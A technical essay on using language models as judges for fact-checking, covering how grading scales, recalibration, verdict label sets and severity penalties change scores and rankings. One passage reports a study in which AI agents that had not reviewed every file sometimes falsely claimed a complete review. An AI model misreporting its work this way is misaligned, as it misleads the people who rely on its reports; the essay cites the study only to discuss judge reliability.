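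VERDI is weakest when the reasoning is consistent but wrong. In 59% of the errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the reasoning steps agreed with the verdict. If a judge misreads "1934" as "1932" at the start, the rest of its reasoning may be fully consistent with that mistake. Repeated runs would expose the mistake only if the judge sometimes read the date correctly.

### How the scale changes the score

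A written score also depends on the range that the prompt offers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 questions and tasks from six benchmarks, then grade those same answers on thirteen scales. Only the lowest and highest scores in the prompt changed. Six scales started at 0 and ended at 1, 5, 10, 50, 100 or 1,000. The other seven were 3 to 15, −5 to 5, −5 to 2, 0.3 to 0.7, 0.74 to 1.48, −3.7 to 8.9 and −2.35 to 7.85. To compare them, the researchers converted every score to a range of 0 to 100:

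normalised score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

Across the twelve other scales, 14.2% of the normalised scores differed from the score on the 0 to 5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Rounding to the nearest whole number on the 0 to 5 scale can account for a difference of at most 10 points.

The 0 to 1 scale is especially relevant because people tend to read such scores as probabilities. On that scale, 356 scores (15.6%) moved by more than 10 points, compared with 9.6% on the 0 to 10 scale and 10.7% on the 0 to 100 scale. The average score was also 0.5 to 4.4 points lower than on the 0 to 5 scale for all six benchmarks. A rule that deletes every claim scored below 0.8 may therefore delete different claims from a rule that deletes every claim scored below 4 out of 5, although the cut-offs are arithmetically the same.

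In a further test with 0 to 100 as the reference, two ranges with odd maxima changed many scores substantially. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, 59.2% of the scores moved by more than 10 points, and on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% did. On the second scale, the judge gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100 even though it looks close to the maximum. Other odd maxima had little effect. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, only 12.1% of the scores moved that far, partly because a score of 2.0 there converts to about 95.

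Nobody is likely to grade claims from 6.2 to 7.2, but the failure shows that the judge tends to give familiar numbers instead of working out where an answer falls within the range. Explicitly telling the judge to give a fully correct answer the maximum score cut the share of large changes from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems graded on that scale. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

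The scale mattered less for tasks with checkable answers. On average, 11.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points in mathematics, science and coding, compared with 19.9% on four benchmarks that Kim and colleagues class as requiring more judgement. But Arena-Hard, in the second group, had a lower rate (9.9%) than competition mathematics (14.6%). The highest rate, 26.0%, was on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, something one might expect to be fairly easy to check.

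The effect of changing the scale also depended heavily on the judge model. Between the 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48 scales, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. When GPT-5-mini graded answers from eight writer models, its average scores fell by up to 9.8 points on the worst scale, but the ranking of the eight models never changed. A change of scale may therefore have little effect on comparisons between models but still change which individual claims pass a fixed cut-off.

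Some of these changes may not be caused by the scale. Kim and colleagues set the judges to vary as little as possible between runs, but they don't report how often a score changes when a judge grades the same answer twice on the same scale, so it's unclear how much of the 14.2% is ordinary variation.

### Agreement with people on three scales

Kim and colleagues' main results show that scores change with the scale, but don't show which scale is best. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' scores with those of twelve graduate students. Both groups graded 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on all three. The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when the two groups' average scores match exactly and falls if one group is consistently stricter,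 even if both rank the items in the same order.

| Scale | ICC, all items | Average gap, all items | ICC, TruthfulQA | Average gap, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.565 | 15.7% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.404 | 16.6% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.476 | 16.2% |

The gaps are percentages of the scale's full range. Agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, overall and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. But the average gap on TruthfulQA varied by less than one percentage point between scales, and 25 questions are too few to draw firm conclusions from the differences in ICC. On other benchmarks, the 0 to 10 scale did best for conversations and the 0 to 100 scale did best for sentence similarity. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the best range varied between judges and datasets. A scale of 0 to 5 is a reasonable default, but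 a developer should test it on the kind of claims the judge will grade.

TruthfulQA comes closest to grading isolated claims, and also shows why agreement with people isn't the same as accuracy. One answer attributed the line "You cannot find peace by avoiding life" to Michael Cunningham's *The Hours*. People rated it 3.07 out of 5 on average, while the models gave it 0. Some people may have chosen a middling score because they didn't know who wrote the line. Li and colleagues found that the worst disagreements often depended on one detail like this, with nothing else in the item to guide the grader. An isolated claim often consists of just one detail.

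Slightly rewording the prompt can also change scores. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to prompts without changing their meaning. They used a statistical model to separate the quality of each answer from the way the judge used the scale. None of the seven judges was acceptably reliable on every criterion. On the correctness of answers, the criterion closest to fact-checking, only Gemini 2.5 Flash met both of the study's thresholds. In a separate test on conversations, a five-point scale was modestly more reliable than a three-point scale, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

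These studies show that scores vary, but they don't show that verdicts would have stayed the same, because none of them asked the same judges to choose between supported, unverifiable and refuted under the same prompt changes. They also mostly graded whole answers, often for several qualities at once. Kim and colleagues asked for one number covering correctness, completeness and quality, without explaining what the intermediate scores meant. A judge might score more consistently if given one claim, one passage and a clear definition of each score.

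### What recalibration can repair

A developer can correct some of these problems without changing the judge. People label a sample of graded claims, and a program learns from the labels how to adjust the judge's raw scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) describes this method's advantage over retraining the judge, which has to be repeated whenever the grading criteria, the subject or the underlying model changes.

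Platt scaling is one common choice. It replaces a raw score s with

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

where the program chooses a and b to fit the labels. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It can fit any function that never decreases as s increases. The new score estimates whatever people labelled, either the truth of the claims or the correctness of the verdicts.

Suppose 70% of the claims that a judge scores at 0.9 are true, along with 50% of those at 0.7 and 20% of those at 0.4 (again, invented figures). The judge is consistently too generous, so replacing the three scores with 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 makes them calibrated. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models consistently graded medical diagnoses more strictly than doctors on an expert panel did. Isotonic regression, fitted mainly to 300 of the panel's scores, raised the models' grades and brought them closer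 to one another. It also narrowed their range, because the maximum remained 5.

Recalibrating scores with a function that never decreases can't correct their order. If the judge gave 0.9 to a false claim and 0.4 to a true one, the false claim will still score at least as high. Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves AUROC unchanged. Recalibration also does little for saturated scores. If nearly all of them are 0.999 and they carry no information about which verdicts are right, the best it can do is replace them all with the judge's overall accuracy.

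*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) illustrates how a recalibrated judge can get the average right while providing little information about individual cases. Recalibrating judges' scores against workers' ratings reduced the average bias to at most 0.003. Calibrating the probability that a worker's rating would be 7 or higher instead gave an estimated share of such ratings that was off by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a constant that didn't use the judge's scores did about as well.

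The same study shows that scores need to be calibrated to predict the quantity the decision depends on. Scores calibrated to predict the average rating were poor at predicting what share of ratings would reach 7, with a typical error of 10.7 percentage points. A program that deletes doubtful claims should therefore calibrate the probability that each claim is true, rather than calibrate an average quality rating and then apply a cutoff.

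Flexible calibration methods need more labels. In tests for *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), isotonic regression memorised its training cases when the scores took only a few different values, while Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers, still worked well. Written scores are especially likely to take only a few values. On the 0 to 5 scale, Kim and colleagues' judge gave exactly 5 to 78.9% of the answers.

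A correction also applies only to the setup that produced its training scores. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) fits a separate function for every judge and subject area. Choi and colleagues argue that a prompt with a different structure amounts to a new measuring instrument and needs its own tests. VERDI's regression, fitted to Indeed's data, scored 0.86 on held-out cases from the same source but only 0.52 on SummEval.

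Replacing the judge therefore means recalibrating the scores, but it may not require much new labelling. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) provides a set of 32 conversations that people have already scored. Each new judge grades the same 32, and a program adjusts its scores to match the distribution of the human scores. A team that grades factual claims could keep a similar set and regrade it whenever the judge, the prompt or the scale changes. Matching the distributions would make the new judge's scores comparable with the old ones, but the team would still need to check whether true claims scored higher than false ones.

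## What the three verdicts mean and how well judges apply them

A written definition can tell a judge when to answer "refuted", which is more than most prompts offer for a score of 0.62. But small details of the definition decide many verdicts. Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), in *From RAG to Reality*, wrote a set of rules for grading claims against the abstracts of scientific papers. Put in terms of supported, unverifiable and refuted, their prompt tells a language model to apply four rules in order:

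1. If the text isn't a well-formed claim, answer "unverifiable".
2. If one abstract supports the entire claim and no other abstract contradicts it, answer "supported".
3. If an abstract directly contradicts the claim, for example by giving a different number, answer "refuted".
4. Otherwise, answer "unverifiable".

Suppose one source says the Wexcombe Bridge opened in 1932 and an equally good one says 1934. The claim that it opened in 1932 fails rule 2 because of the second source, so it counts as refuted under rule 3. The claim that it opened in 1934 would be refuted too, although one of the two dates is probably right. Rule 2 also requires a single abstract to support the whole claim. If one abstract says the bridge opened in the same year as the railway station and another dates the station to 1932, the two together establish that the bridge opened in 1932, but the verdict under the rules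 is "unverifiable".

A judge can avoid both problems by considering all the passages together and asking separately whether they support the claim and whether they contradict it.

| | Nothing contradicts the claim | Something contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The passages support the whole claim | supported | unverifiable, or "conflicting" if that label exists |
| The passages don't support the whole claim | unverifiable | refuted |

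A source that doesn't mention a fact normally counts as neither supporting nor contradicting it. An exception is a source that would have to include the fact if it were true, such as a complete register of bridges opened in 1932 that doesn't list the bridge in the claim.

### Why unverifiable is not the midpoint

Support and contradiction are matters of degree. Let s be the strength of the supporting evidence, from 0 to 1, and r the strength of the refuting evidence. They can come from different passages, so they don't have to add up to 1. A program that needs a single number could use

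(1 + s − r) / 2,

which is 1 for full support with no refutation and 0 for the reverse.

| Evidence on "the bridge opened in 1932" | s | r | Single number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable source gives 1932 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 |
| A reliable source gives 1934 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| The search finds nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two reliable sources give 1932 and 1934 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| A weak source suggests 1932 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.65 |
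| A reliable source gives 1932, a weaker one 1934 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The single number depends only on the difference between s and r, so it doesn't measure how much evidence there is. A score of 0.5 can result from too little evidence, in which case the program should search again, or from plenty of conflicting evidence, in which case someone should work out which source to trust. The score also isn't the probability that the claim is true, which after a failed search still depends on how reliable the writer model is.

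For similar reasons, Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan (2025), in *FACT5*, kept "unverifiable" off their scale of truth. They collected 150 statements that professional fact-checkers had rated and mapped the ratings to five steps, from false (1) through half true (3) to true (5). Models could also answer "unverifiable". Evidence shows a half-true statement to be partly right, whereas an unverifiable statement lacks evidence, so it has no sensible distance from any of the five steps. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore left these answers out of the average error.

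Leaving unverifiable statements out of the average lets a model lower its error by calling the hard statements unverifiable. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average covered only 89 of the 150 statements when the model worked from memory and 101 when it could search the web. An error figure calculated this way should be reported with the number of excluded statements.

### How many labels to use

Published label sets categorize evidence differently. AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a benchmark of real-world claims, adds a label for conflicting evidence. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) uses "partially supported" for answers that are correct but leave out part of a reference answer.

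| Label set | Example | Difference from supported, unverifiable and refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, not supported | FActScore | Merges unverifiable with refuted |
| Supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | AVeriTeC | Separates conflicting evidence from missing evidence |
| Supported, partially supported, unsupported | Zhang | Merges unverifiable with refuted, and also grades completeness |
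| Five steps from false to true, plus unverifiable | FACT5 | Also grades how much of a statement is true |

Few studies have tested one system with several label sets. *Cherry-pick Override* comes closest. In it, a panel of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) graded AVeriTeC claims by majority vote, first with three labels and then with "conflicting" as a fourth. Adding the fourth label lowered accuracy from 95% to 78% on 100 claims whose correct label was supported or refuted, and the panel called 17 of these claims conflicting. Of 150 claims whose correct label was conflicting, the panel called 89% supported or refuted when it had three labels. When it had four, it called 77% conflicting.

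The value of the fourth label therefore depends on how common conflicts are. At these rates, and leaving aside claims with missing evidence, the label increases the number of correct verdicts only if conflicting claims make up more than about 18% of the total. They make up 7.6% of AVeriTeC's development set. A developer might still want the label, because a wrong "refuted" can do more damage than an unnecessary "conflicting". The four-label prompt also contained detailed instructions and examples for the new label, so the change in accuracy isn't due to the number of labels alone.

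On a five-label scale, many of the errors are between neighbouring labels. The best results in FACT5 came from Mistral-7B with web search. It labelled 45% of the false statements "false" and another 48% "mostly false", so merging the two labels would have raised its accuracy on false statements to 93%. Merging "true" with "mostly true" would have raised its accuracy on true statements from 22% to 66%. These figures overstate the model's accuracy, because Chowdhury and colleagues took the best of three attempts at each statement. The middle labels are useful for a politician's statement that mixes several facts. A claim that a program has already split off from a longer answer is less likely to be half true, so the extra labels would add errors for little benefit.

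### How often judges pick a side

Unverifiable claims can be hard to recognise even for a system trained on the three labels. Galimzianova and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small text classifier, on claims that subject experts had labelled. On 360 held-out claims, it identified 82% of the refuted claims and 79% of the supported ones, but only 60% of the unverifiable ones. It called 29 of the 89 unverifiable claims supported and 7 refuted. Qwen3-8B, the language model that received the four rules, did worse overall and misclassified 43% of a similar set. Unlike DeBERTa, it mostly confused supported claims with refuted ones.

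*Cherry-pick Override* measured how often language-model judges answer "supported" or "refuted" when the correct label is "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". The judges received the evidence AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, so a failed search couldn't explain their mistakes. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but qualified it for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. AVeriTeC labels the claim "conflicting", but the panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

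The table shows how often the panel and four newer models, each judging alone, answered "supported" or "refuted" when neither was the correct label.

| Judge | Conflicting evidence (150 claims) | Not enough evidence (35 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three models | 18.7% | 17.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |

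With only 35 claims in the last column, most of the differences between the columns could be due to chance. A second test used VitaminC-Mixed, a set of claims with supporting and refuting passages taken from Wikipedia pages before and after an edit. The four newer models picked a side on 24% to 38% of the conflicting claims, and three of them did so more often when evidence was missing. The judges therefore seem to underuse both labels that avoid taking a side. Some of the Wikipedia conflicts may not be real, since an edit can simply bring a page up to date, in which case the later version is the right one to follow. The two failures still need different fixes, because a better search can supply missing evidence but doesn't help a judge that already has both sides.

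The judges made these errors even though the prompt listed four situations that call for "conflicting", warned against reducing such cases to "refuted", and gave three worked examples, all with "conflicting" as the answer. With a neutral prompt that only named the four labels and explained each in a few words, the newer models picked a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. Removing the examples and the list of situations from the detailed prompt, but keeping a definition and the warning, made little difference to GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 but made the other two models considerably worse. The paper is inconsistent about which prompt led to fewer false "conflicting" verdicts, naming the neutral one in one place and the detailed one in another.

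The study tested whether the judges had missed the conflict or had detected it and picked a side anyway. It gave each model the same claim and evidence in a new conversation, without mentioning verdicts. It asked whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims they had correctly graded as supported or refuted, the two models reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The study excluded the other two models' results because they often failed to report a conflict even for claims they had labelled conflicting.

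This shows that the two models could identify the conflict when asked about it, but not that they detected it while choosing the verdict. A further test came closer to showing this by having the judge list the evidence for and against the claim before giving a verdict with the list in view. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of these its list contained evidence for the other side.

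Making the lists reduced the errors by 8 to 11 percentage points for three of the four models. For GPT-5.6 Terra, much of that gain came from using "conflicting" more often. It picked a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims but wrongly applied "conflicting" to 11 more claims that had a clear answer.

Majority voting also hid some signs of error. In 13 of the 27 errors for which all three panel members had returned a verdict, one member had voted "conflicting" and the other two outvoted it. If a single "conflicting" vote had decided the verdict, the panel's error rate on conflicting claims would have fallen from 18.7% to 10.0%, but its accuracy on claims with a clear answer would also have fallen, from 78% to 67%.

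### Fixing the definition before measuring accuracy

All these error rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels being right. Its annotators' overall agreement had a kappa of 0.619, which is usually considered substantial, but AVeriTeC doesn't report agreement for each label. Most of the claims are supported or refuted, so the overall figure could be high even if annotators often disagreed about "conflicting".

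*Cherry-pick Override* reports an attempt to check the labels that got no further than a trial round, in which two reviewers labelled 20 claims using the same written instructions. One reviewer judged three claims genuinely conflicting and the other judged two, with no overlap, so they agreed on the other 15 claims (75%). Reviewers who picked three and two claims at random would agree 78% of the time on average, so kappa was slightly negative (−0.14). Twenty claims are too few to estimate how reliable the benchmark is, but the result suggests that people find it hard to agree on what "conflicting" means. The paper therefore describes all its error rates as relative to the dataset's labels.

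The label also covers several situations. Under the study's prompt, a claim is conflicting if sources disagree about it, if one part is true and another false, or if it is literally true but leaves out important context. Splitting compound claims removes some of these cases. One of the prompt's examples is a claim that a country had 75,000 flu deaths in one year and almost none in the next, where only the second figure is right. Splitting it gives one refuted claim and one supported claim. The error rates may therefore be quite different for a system that splits answers first.

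Zhang's experiments show that a definition can even determine which kind of judge looks best. They used 200 questions from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several interpretations. For each question, the judge compared a complete answer and a partial answer separately with the reference answer. Zhang made the partial answers by keeping only the first half of the dataset's short answers, so every claim in them could be correct. The table shows how often each judge labelled the partial answers as partially supported.

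| Judge | Splits the answer into claims | Grades the answer whole | Splits the reference into claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% |

A judge that splits the answer into parts can find support for every part and still miss an omission. Splitting the reference instead produces a list of what the answer should contain, which makes omissions easier to detect. In a smaller test, the answer-splitting judge still did worse than whole-answer grading when explicitly asked to consider completeness. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting the answer did at least as well as grading it whole.

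Zhang then labelled 60 answers from the study's three datasets by hand and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all of them partial answers from ASQA. One correctly gave 6 December 1865 as the date the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified, but the reference also covered its passage through Congress. The original label was "partially supported", while Zhang considered the answer supported.

Those nine changes reversed the ranking. GPT-4.1 had been right on 49 of the 60 answers when it split the answer and 56 when it split the reference. With Zhang's labels, the figures became 54 and 51. For all three judges, splitting the answer now did best and splitting the reference did worst. The differences are small, and one person supplied all the new labels, so the test can't show which design is better in general. It does show that a judge's accuracy figure is meaningless until the developer decides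 whether "supported" means correct or complete. For checking individual claims, correctness is the natural choice, and a separate metric such as recall can measure completeness.

The boundary between refuted and unverifiable also needs care. One claim in Galimzianova and colleagues' data is that all water sources are probably contaminated with antibiotics at harmful levels. The cited papers found contamination only in engineered water systems. The experts labelled the claim a contradiction because it generalises far beyond the evidence. It looks more like an unverifiable claim under the prompt's rules, because finding antibiotics in some places doesn't show that other places are free of them. A judge that followed those rules and answered "unverifiable" would have been marked wrong.

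### "Not found" and "cannot be checked"

An "unverifiable" verdict, like a "supported" one, depends on which sources were searched. For example, a date that can't be verified through a web search can be refuted once someone adds the county record to the sources.

In the FACT5 experiments, Mistral-7B called 78 of the 150 statements unverifiable on its first attempt without a search. With a system that split the statements, searched the web and answered questions about each part, the number fell to 15. For Gemini 1.5 Flash it fell only from 61 to 49. Fact-checkers had reached a verdict on every statement, so all 150 were checkable in principle. Although Mistral called far fewer statements unverifiable with the system, its accuracy, averaged over the labels, rose only from 14% to 27%.

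Some claims are unverifiable however good the search is. Nine of the 20 claims in the trial round for *Cherry-pick Override* had no definite condition under which they would be true. Four lacked a time, four used words such as "secure" or "unfair" without a standard for applying them, and one concerned an open-ended set of future experiments. The claim "The bridge carries two lanes of traffic" also lacks a time. If the county later widened the bridge, the claim could be true of 1932 and false of today, so no document can settle it until someone adds a date.

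A system should therefore record why a claim is unverifiable. A claim marked "not found" needs another search, and its record should include the collection and date of the last search. A claim marked "cannot be checked as written" should be rewritten or left out of the grading. Galimzianova and colleagues' rules use the same label for badly formed text and for claims that the abstracts don't settle, so readers can't tell which claims are worth another search.

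The distinction is also lost if the judge fills gaps from memory. When Zhang replaced the reference with one from another example, 34% to 50% of the verdicts on ASQA changed, but at most 5% did on TruthfulQA. An unrelated reference can't support an answer, so every "supported" verdict should have changed. The judges may have recognised TruthfulQA's well-known misconceptions and graded the answers from memory. But this can't be the full explanation, because their accuracy fell to between 55% and 75% when they had no reference.

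### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

Judges can be very consistent when they grade the same material again. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that had to review a set of files and report on them. In 774 cases, the agent hadn't opened every file. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether the agent's report admitted this, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review. The judge graded each report eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 705 cases (91.1%). A single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time.

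These labels differ from supported, unverifiable and refuted. The judge also had an easier task than most fact-checkers, because its input listed exactly which files the agent had and hadn't opened, and search results are seldom so clear. In 43 of the 69 cases where the eight verdicts differed, the disagreement was over whether a report had claimed a complete review or merely failed to mention the gap. A more precise definition might make this distinction clearer too.

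A judge can give the same verdict on every run and still be wrong. If it misreads a passage 99% of the time, eight runs will all give the same wrong verdict about 92% of the time (0.99⁸). Different models can also share a misreading. In 14 of the 27 panel errors in *Cherry-pick Override*, all three models picked the same side. To find out whether a judge is right, someone has to compare its verdicts with labels from another source, such as people who have read the evidence.

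The same model can give different verdicts on different hosting services. *Cherry-pick Override* ran gpt-oss-120b on two services with the same prompt, the same claims and settings that should have minimised random variation. The verdicts matched on only 217 of 279 claims (78%). On the claims labelled conflicting, the model picked a side 48% of the time on one service and 39% on the other. A judge's error rate measured on one service may therefore not hold on another.

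## Turning verdicts into severity penalties

To compare two graded answers, a program has to combine each answer's verdicts into one number. It can do this by deducting points for every claim that isn't supported, with a larger deduction for a worse verdict. These deductions are severity penalties. If an answer has U unverifiable claims and R refuted claims, then

penalty = uU + rR, with 0 ≤ u ≤ r,

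where u is the deduction for an unverifiable claim and r the deduction for a refuted one. Supported claims cost nothing, and a lower total is better.

The definitions of the verdicts determine their order but not the distances between them. When a writer model states a claim as fact, the best outcome is that the evidence supports the claim, and the worst is that the evidence refutes it. This order ranks the evidence, not the chance that the claim is true. With r = 1, a developer can set u to 0.1 or 0.9 without contradicting the definitions.

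### Ordinal and interval scales

Stevens (1946) argued in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that different kinds of measurement permit different arithmetic. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, the numbers only give an order, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences also mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Only conversions of the form x′ = ax + b, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, preserve this property, because they stretch every part of the scale equally.

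If the values on a scale change but their order doesn't, the median (the middle value) still falls on the same item, while the mean may not. Stevens wrote that means on an ordinal scale are in error to the extent that the steps between values are unequal. He advised caution about conclusions drawn from them but didn't want to ban them, since they often lead to useful results. He also wrote that if a scale still serves its purpose after all its values are squared, it isn't an interval scale. Squaring penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 gives 0, 0.25 and 1, which keeps the three verdicts in the same order.

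Liddell and Kruschke (2018) showed in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that averaging ordinal labels as if they were evenly spaced numbers can produce a difference where none exists, hide a real one, or put two groups in the wrong order. They surveyed the articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which are ratings from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the labels as evenly spaced numbers.

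An invented example shows how average labels can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose every claim has a hidden degree of badness, and a judge labels it 0 if the badness is below 1, 1 if it is between 1 and 2, and 2 if it is higher. Model X's claims have an average badness of 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and model Y's have an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both are normally distributed, the average label is 0.47 for X and 0.16 for Y. X looks worse even though its claims are less bad on average, because their wider spread puts more of them above the cut-offs.

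Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit models, which estimate the hidden quantity and the cut-offs from the frequency of each label. These models suit verdicts less well than opinion ratings. They assume that all the labels divide up one hidden quantity, but a claim can be unverifiable because evidence is missing or because good sources conflict.

Adding up penalties can also be defended as a decision about how much each kind of error matters, rather than as a measurement. An editor who would accept five unverifiable claims to avoid two refuted ones has judged their relative severity, and penalties based on such judgments can legitimately be added. It is a mistake to use 0, 1 and 2 because they were convenient codes for the verdicts, and then read the total as if someone had chosen those numbers to reflect severity.

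### Two answers and the weight at which they tie

Suppose answer A describes a famous bridge in ten claims, of which sources support eight and refute two. Answer B describes the little-known Wexcombe Bridge, also in ten claims. Sources support five of them and don't settle the other five. With r = 1, the better answer depends on u:

| u | Penalty for A (8 supported, 2 refuted) | Penalty for B (5 supported, 5 unverifiable) | Better answer |
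|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | B |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | B |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | A |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | A |

Lowering u from 0.5 to 0.25 is the same as squaring the penalties, which keeps the verdicts in the same order but can still change the winner. Only the ratio of u to r affects the ranking, because doubling both weights doubles both totals.

Familiar metrics also depend on a choice of weights. Factual precision, which is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, equals 1 minus the penalty per claim when u = r = 1. Reporting only the number of refuted claims amounts to setting u to 0, which gives B a penalty of 0.

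### Comparisons that hold for every choice of weights

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights at all. Three lines of algebra show which:

1. penalty = uU + rR
2. = uU + uR + rR − uR
3. = u(U + R) + (r − u)R

Since 0 ≤ u ≤ r, both u and r − u are nonnegative. So if one answer has no more refuted claims than another, and no more refuted and unverifiable claims in total, it can't have a higher penalty under any permitted weights. The reverse also holds, because the penalty is R when u = 0 and r = 1, and U + R when u = r = 1. An answer that is worse on either count therefore has a higher penalty under at least one of these weightings.

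When two answers have the same number of claims, one meets the condition exactly when it has no more refuted claims and no fewer supported ones than the other. Suppose answer C has eight supported claims, one unverifiable and one refuted. C is at least as good as A whatever the weights, because it has the same number of supported claims and one refuted claim instead of two. The ranking of C and B depends on the weights, because C has more supported claims but B has no refuted ones.

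The algebra also works for answers of different lengths, but the comparison means less. An empty answer has a penalty of 0, so it would score at least as well as every other answer. Dividing the total penalty by the number of claims avoids this, but then a writer model can lower its average penalty by adding obviously true claims.

When neither answer is better under all weights, the developer can calculate where they tie. Let Uₓ and Rₓ be the counts for one answer and Uᵧ and Rᵧ those for the other. The penalties are equal when

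u/r = (Rᵧ − Rₓ) / (Uₓ − Uᵧ).

This gives (2 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 0.4 for B and A, and (1 − 0)/(5 − 1) = 0.25 for B and C. A reader who considers an unverifiable claim less than 0.4 times as bad as a refuted one should prefer B to A.

A developer who publishes a penalty should therefore also publish the three counts and, for important comparisons, the tie point. Readers can then apply their own weights. The tie point also shows how sensitive a ranking is to the weights. If the published u is 0.5 and the tie is at 0.4, a small change would reverse the ranking.

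### When a claim is worth making

A penalty also determines which claims a writer model should leave out if it wants the best score. Suppose a true claim earns 1 point, a false claim costs r points, and silence earns 0. A claim with probability p of being true then has an expected score of

p − r(1 − p).

This is above zero only if p > r/(1 + r). The threshold is 0.5 for r = 1, 0.75 for r = 3 and 0.9 for r = 9. With no penalty for errors, the threshold is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making.

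Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame this last case for much of the confident guessing in language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model, in each question, the confidence target t, the penalty for a wrong answer, and that "I don't know" scores 0. The penalty is t/(1 − t), the threshold formula solved for r. Their text gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

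Kalai and colleagues think a penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They argue for stating t because a model can then adapt to it, and graders can be objective even if the number is arbitrary. Cautious and bold models do best under different penalties, and a model can't adapt to a penalty that isn't stated. Training a model to follow a stated target is a further problem. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier training method failed to produce distinct behaviour at different targets.

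Results for two OpenAI models show that a tie point can also settle an argument. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post with the same title as the paper, gives these figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. With a penalty of r for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26r and o4-mini scores 24 − 75r. The scores are equal when r = 2/49, or about 0.04, and any larger penalty favours gpt-5-thinking-mini. A penalty below 0.04 would mean that a model should answer even when it has only a 4% chance of being right. Almost nobody would defend that weighting, so the choice of r hardly affects which model ranks higher here.

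For claims graded against search results, the calculation needs the third verdict as well. Let a be the chance that a search confirms a true claim and b the chance that it refutes a false one. Assume that the judge makes no other mistakes, so all remaining claims are unverifiable. The expected score of a claim is then

pa − r(1 − p)b − u[p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)],

and the claim is worth making only if

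p > [rb + u(1 − b)] / [a + rb + u(a − b)].

The table gives this threshold for r = 1 and some invented search results.

| What the search settles | u = 0 | u = 0.25 | u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true and all false claims | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
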